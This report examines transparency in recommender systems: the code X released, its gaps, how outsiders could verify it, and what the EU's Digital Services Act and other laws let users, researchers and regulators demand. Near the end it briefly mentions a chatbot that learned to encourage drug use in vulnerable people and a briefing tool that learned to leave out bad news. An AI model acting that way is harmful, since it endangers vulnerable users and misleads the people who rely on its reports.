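The August release added the signal weights that Antipov lists, one of the most important omissions from the 2025 code. It also revealed some specific policies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment in the code quotes the relevant law. An outside test could have shown that such posts were missing, but the tester might have attributed their absence to the ranking model.

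Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company (excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). But they don't get the model that ranks real feeds. X's notes describe the trained model released in May as a "mini" Phoenix. It has two transformer layers and represents users and posts with vectors of 256 numbers. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the live model's learned numbers among what X still hasn't published.

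The difference between models can change the order of a feed. Suppose the mini model gives the man in the gardening example a 2 per cent chance of replying to the tomato question. Under the August weights, with the discount for unfamiliar authors, the question scores 0.09 and ranks above the pumpkin photograph, which scores 0.075. If the production model put his chance of replying at 1.5 per cent, the question would score 0.071 and rank below the photograph, even though the published formula would be correct in both cases.

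Business Standard reports that X also let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code before its release, but it doesn't name them or report any findings. Others can't treat the review as independent confirmation that the system works as X describes without knowing who the specialists were, what they could see and whether they found problems.

### Do the releases make X transparent?

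Musk defended the January release by saying that people could at least watch X struggle to improve its algorithm. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases offer only "a pretense" of transparency, because nobody could use them for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased however carefully engineers design it.

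These criticisms date from February 2026, and later releases answered some of them. Lazzaroni could now run a model and would have its signal weights, though it isn't the real model. Foroughifar's objection still stands. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes the lack of training data as unsurprising because the data are sensitive, but an auditor still can't check them for bias. Thickstun's claim that auditing is impossible seems too strong, given what Bekavac and Mayer learned about badges and political labels from an older and less complete release.

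X says it withholds the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking because spammers and other bad actors could use them to get round its rules. This is plausible, since someone who knew the exact score at which X treats a post as spam could keep rewriting an advertisement until it scored just below that.

But X's reason deserves some scepticism, because the company withheld the signal weights "for security reasons" in January and then published them in August. It may have changed its mind about the risk, or the risk may never have been serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* argued in response to the 2023 release that the danger of gaming isn't in principle an argument against transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms resist it better. Some secrecy may be necessary, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't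 judge whether a particular omission is justified. They suggest using their dead ends as a list of things to request under EU law, which would let researchers examine some material without X publishing it.

X said it wanted the August release to let users work out why certain posts appear in their feeds, whether the system treats people fairly and whether X is restricting their own reach (statement quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

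The company has made the most progress on telling users what limits their reach. A new page called Under the Hood lets some users download a list of labels that may reduce the visibility of their accounts or posts. X is testing the page on a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. If the gardener's account were selected, she could check whether her tomato question had a label, but she couldn't find out why if one of the private Grok systems had applied it.

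### Questions that code leaves open

Fairness and the reasons behind a particular feed are harder to judge from code, because both depend on things that X keeps elsewhere.

| What outsiders lack | What they can't find out |
|---|---|
| The production model's learned numbers | How likely X thought the man was to reply to the tomato question, and whether a blue badge raises an author's score |
| The training data | Whose behaviour the model learned from, and whether some groups are missing |
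| The live settings | Which optional features are on, and for which users |
| Grok's prompts, definitions and stored labels | Why X labelled a post as spam, and how often it mislabels harmless posts |
| Records of what X showed people | How often each rule affects a feed, and whose posts lose most |
| Proof that X runs the published code | Whether any of the published rules apply to a real feed |

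A setting that takes up little of the code can have a large effect on rankings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an optional rule in the August code that, for brand-new users, multiplies the scores of posts from unfamiliar accounts by 0.00001. The rule is off by default. If X turned it on for a test group, the published code would look the same, but the tomato question's score would fall from 0.12 to 0.0000012 for those users, and posts from strangers would sink to the bottom of their rankings.

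Bekavac and Mayer note that a language model may label the same post differently if an auditor runs it again. X generates each of Grok's labels once and stores it, so even an auditor who had Grok and its prompts would need the stored labels to know how X had treated a post.

### Is the published code the running code?

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the 2023 code "highly redacted, incomplete" but saw nothing to suggest it wasn't authentic. Authentic code can still be out of date, or run alongside other code that changes the result. One commenter on Slashdot expected the August code to be mostly genuine but doubted it included the "levers" staff can use on the live system.

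In July 2026, Musk pledged to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X was running the same code (Hall, 2026, *Elon to Open Source X’s Codebase. Believe It When Git Happens*). The release four weeks later left out some code, and the review that Business Standard describes covered the code but not the running system.

Reviewers with access to X's servers could check whether X runs the published code. They would build the program from that code and compare its digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the whole file, with that of the program on the servers. Changing a single character in the file would almost certainly change the fingerprint. They would also have to compare fingerprints for the settings and the trained model, because the same program can produce very different feeds if either is changed.

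The reviewers could also replay real requests. For each one, X would have to supply the user's history, the candidate posts, the settings in use at the time and any random choices the system made. The reviewers would then run this data through the published code and check whether it produced the feed the user saw.

Replaying requests is good at detecting common differences but poor at detecting rare ones. Suppose X secretly boosted one account and this altered one feed in 500. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include at least one altered feed about 86 per cent of the time:

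1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86

If the boost altered only one feed in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The reviewers would do better to choose some requests deliberately, for example from people who had seen posts by Musk or by politicians, whose accounts critics suspect X of favouring.

Any such check would also go out of date, perhaps within two days, since Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Reviewers would need continuing access and the right to choose when to inspect the system.

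## What can users, researchers and regulators demand by law?

X decided what to publish and when, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation to address the transparency and controllability of recommenders.

| Who | What they can demand | From which services | Article |
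|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The main parameters of a recommender, in plain language | All online platforms except small firms | 27 |
| Users | At least one option not based on profiling | Very large ones | 38 |
| Regulators | An explanation of a system's design, logic, functioning and testing | Very large ones | 40(3) |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data, through a national regulator | Very large ones | 40(4) |
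| Other qualifying researchers | Data that is already public on the service | Very large ones | 40(12) |
| Independent auditors | The data and access to premises that they need for a yearly audit | Very large ones | 37 |

"Very large" means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### What a user can ask for

Article 27 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and the reasons for those criteria's relative importance. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter or publish the weights, and that the duty doesn't cover search engines.

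X could therefore satisfy Article 27 by telling the man who saw the tomato question that it favours posts he is likely to reply to and marks down posts from strangers. It wouldn't have to give the weights and discounts that it published voluntarily, or explain why he saw that particular post.

Article 38 takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law. Roughly, profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as his interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts probably isn't profiling, because it uses the man's list of accounts without predicting anything about him. A list of the most popular posts in his country isn't profiling either. These feeds are very different, but the law lets the platform choose which to offer and keep the profiled feed as the default.

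The duty applies to large online shops as well as social networks. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked an EU court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to release it from duties including offering an option without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

### How researchers get data

The DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts and their view counts. The second covers data that only the company holds, such as records of what it recommended to whom.

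Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the application succeeds, the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base sends the platform a formal request. For X, Meta, TikTok and Google, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must also concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children.

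A platform can't refuse a request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it, on the grounds that the platform doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it does, it must also propose an alternative.

This route opened only in late October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules in July. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that the rules cover how platforms must share data and what platforms and national authorities must publish to help researchers apply.

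Companies and researchers disagree about how precise a data request must be. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers warn that they can't specify exactly which data would reveal a risk nobody has identified yet. The list of dead ends in X's code should help researchers make their requests to X more precise.

Source code might also count as data. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the DSA doesn't name code but that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. A right to data clearly covers records of past recommendations, and probably the results of experiments a company has already run. It may not let researchers make a platform run a new experiment, such as rerunning X's model without the man's old replies about tomato blight.

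The older route, for public data, has produced the clearest conflicts. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms are increasingly restricting access to data to stop competing AI companies from training on it. The commercial concern may be real, but the restrictions also shut out academics. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's "addictive design" breaches the DSA* reviews this and other DSA cases against the company.

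### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission (2025) adopted its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. It fined X €120 million for breaching three duties, which Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, identifies from the text of the decision:

- Article 25, on deceptive design. X sold blue badges that had previously shown that Twitter had checked who someone was. The Commission calculated that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.
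- Article 39, on advertising. X's public archive of advertisements was not properly accessible.
- Article 40(12), on public data. Researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles.

None of the three is a duty to explain or change a recommender. However, the decision describes X giving more visibility to replies from paying subscribers, and still more to replies from those on more expensive plans. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell from X's code whether a badge raised or lowered ranking.

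The public learned most of this only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission had issued just a press release. Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked for the text and was refused. The Commission cited the commercial interests of the companies it investigates and said that publication could make them less willing to cooperate. It may be right about that, but withholding the text means outsiders have to take its evidence largely on trust, much as they do with the platforms.

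The Commission still has a separate case open on X's ranking. In January 2026 it extended the case to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok.

### Findings against the feeds themselves

In 2026 the Commission turned to recommender design. It relied on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The law names recommender design as a factor they must consider.

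The first finding, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, scientific research and interviews with experts. The Commission issued the second, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), in July and the third, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, in November.

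| Date in 2026 | Service | Main concern | Change sought in the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Compulsive use, encouraged by features such as infinite scroll and autoplay | Adapt it |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same | Make it less engagement-driven |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time, and test the algorithm regularly |

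Legal demands have become much more specific. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something, so pressing "Not interested" may not be enough to change the feed.

The Commission's claim and Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, in which the button worked well, could both be right. The accounts in the experiment pressed the button on every cooking video. The Commission's claim is about which signal TikTok gives more weight when signals conflict, as when someone presses the button twice and then watches the next ten videos to the end. The Commission hasn't published the internal evidence that would settle the matter.

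Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, since TikTok can work out someone's interests from viewing time and little else. A teenager who can't stop watching videos about dieting would no longer be shown more of them just for watching. But TikTok would also have very little information about people who only watch, and would learn mainly from likes, comments and shares, which have their own problems.

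TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The findings are preliminary, so the company can see the Commission's files and respond before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. A senior EU official acknowledged to AFP that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

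Lawyers disagree about how far the Commission can go. In July, Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) said the finding against Meta had a "contestable legal basis" and was easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The DSA requires effective steps against risk, but it doesn't ban infinite scroll or the use of viewing time. It lists adapting a recommender as one possible step, which leaves room to argue about whether a regulator can insist on a particular step, and a court may have to decide.

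### Audits without a standard

A yearly audit is supposed to catch such failures before the Commission does. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, although the law sets conditions on the auditor's independence.

Before these audits began, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that the DSA gave too little guidance on how to conduct them. They feared "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. The Commission has since adopted rules on audit methods, but these set no figure for how much repeated exposure to harmful material is too much.

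Suppose a platform promises to vary what it shows people who linger on videos about weight loss. An auditor could confirm that the safeguard exists, that staff have documented it and that it runs on every request, even if it only reduces such videos from 40 in every 100 to 36.

Meßmer and Degeling's answer is to audit particular scenarios, in four steps:

1. The auditor studies the platform and decides whom to involve, such as its developers, legal experts and people whom the harm might affect.
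2. They turn a vague risk into a hypothesis they can test. For "harm to mental well-being", this might be that the feed shows too much material about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis.
3. They choose a way to measure it, for example with test accounts, a survey or the code.
4. They report the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and recommend remedies.

In the weight-loss example, the third step would produce the figures 40 and 36, and the platform would have to argue that a drop of 4 was enough. Naming the affected person also matters because a test without vulnerable users can miss harm that falls only on them, as happened with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot.

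Repeating the same scenario can also show what a design change did. Meßmer and Degeling recount that Facebook once counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it. Audits before and after each change could have measured its effect.

A scenario audit still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which scenarios to test and what result counts as a failure. A platform that controlled both choices could pass a scenario audit as easily as it could pass a vague audit.

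The DSA also limits what readers can learn from a published audit report. The report must describe what the auditor examined and how, give the main findings and state an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. It doesn't have to include the recommender's weights or figures for what users saw, and the company can remove confidential information from the public version. Readers of a positive opinion on Article 27 therefore learn that an auditor accepted the platform's description of its recommender, but they can't use the report to check that description against a feed.

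### Australia and China

Other governments have put more emphasis on letting users switch the algorithm off. In September 2026, the Australian government proposed rules on social media algorithms that would let people choose a feed of the accounts they follow (iTnews' *Fed gov targets social media algorithms* (2026)). The proposal, which was not law, would leave open how prominent the choice must be and whether a platform must remember it.

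Requiring platforms to offer a feed of only followed accounts would be more specific than Article 38, which a platform can meet with a list of popular posts. Compliance would also be easy to check, because any post from an account the user doesn't follow would break the rule. But such a feed may undo less of the algorithm's influence than supporters hope, since switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on users' opinions in an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

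Since March 2022, China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have required companies to offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Companies must also let users select or delete the labels used to target them. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

The right to delete tags goes further than anything in Article 38, but it works best if a system stores its profiles as readable labels, because the television viewer whose profile is two unlabelled numbers has no tag to delete. China's registration duty shows that a regulator can learn more about algorithms while users and independent researchers learn little, and that the regulator may want the knowledge for its own purposes.

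### Tools with a single reader

Most of these rights don't apply to private summarisers. The DSA defines a recommender as a system "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise information, and an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public at their request. A tool that drafts a manager's weekly report from her team's records doesn't spread information to the public, so it meets neither definition. The manager can't use Article 27 to demand its main parameters, and researchers can't use Article 40 to request its data.

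| Tool | Digital Services Act | EU data-protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries inside a very large social network | Risk assessment applies, and the recommender duties may | The user can get her own data | Few duties specific to adapting to a reader |
| An assistant that searches the web and remembers its user | May apply if it counts as a search engine | The user can get her own data | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI |
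| A briefing tool at work that learns from edits | None of the duties above | The manager can get her own data, usually from her employer | Stricter duties if the employer uses it to evaluate staff |

A feature that picks out posts and condenses them could count as a recommender, because it selects information and gives it prominence. Even if it doesn't, the platform must consider it when assessing risks, because the wording quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* covers recommenders "and any other relevant algorithmic system".

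Article 38 of the DSA applies to very large search engines that use recommenders, but the DSA's definition of a recommender mentions only online platforms. The maker of a web assistant could therefore argue that Article 38 doesn't cover the assistant, even if it counts as a search engine with more than 45 million users. Opponents could reply that this reading would make the article's reference to search engines pointless.

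EU data-protection law applies to all three tools, because clicks, edits and stored preferences are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. The manager can request a copy of her data, ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, in some circumstances, object to profiling or have the data deleted. At work, the request usually goes to the employer, on whose behalf the software company processes the data. The copy might contain a readable list of preferences or only a vector.

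A user has a weak legal claim to know why a summariser left out a particular item. The law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision mainly when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Leaving a supplier's complaint out of a user's report will seldom have such effects.

Where the right applies, it can be strong. In a 2025 case about a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that the company had to explain how it actually used her data, and that handing over a mathematical formula wasn't enough. The court suggested that the company might do this by saying how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one for the complaint that missed the manager's report.

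The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance, so a tool that summarised each employee's year for a pay review could count as high-risk. Once those rules take effect, an employee harmed by the resulting decision could ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The manager who reads the summary doesn't have this right. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that had learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable people might break that rule, but a briefing tool that had learned to leave out bad news probably wouldn't.

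None of the three laws gives the manager a general right to know what her briefing left out. Her employer can get such a right by contract if it buys only tools that record what they leave out.
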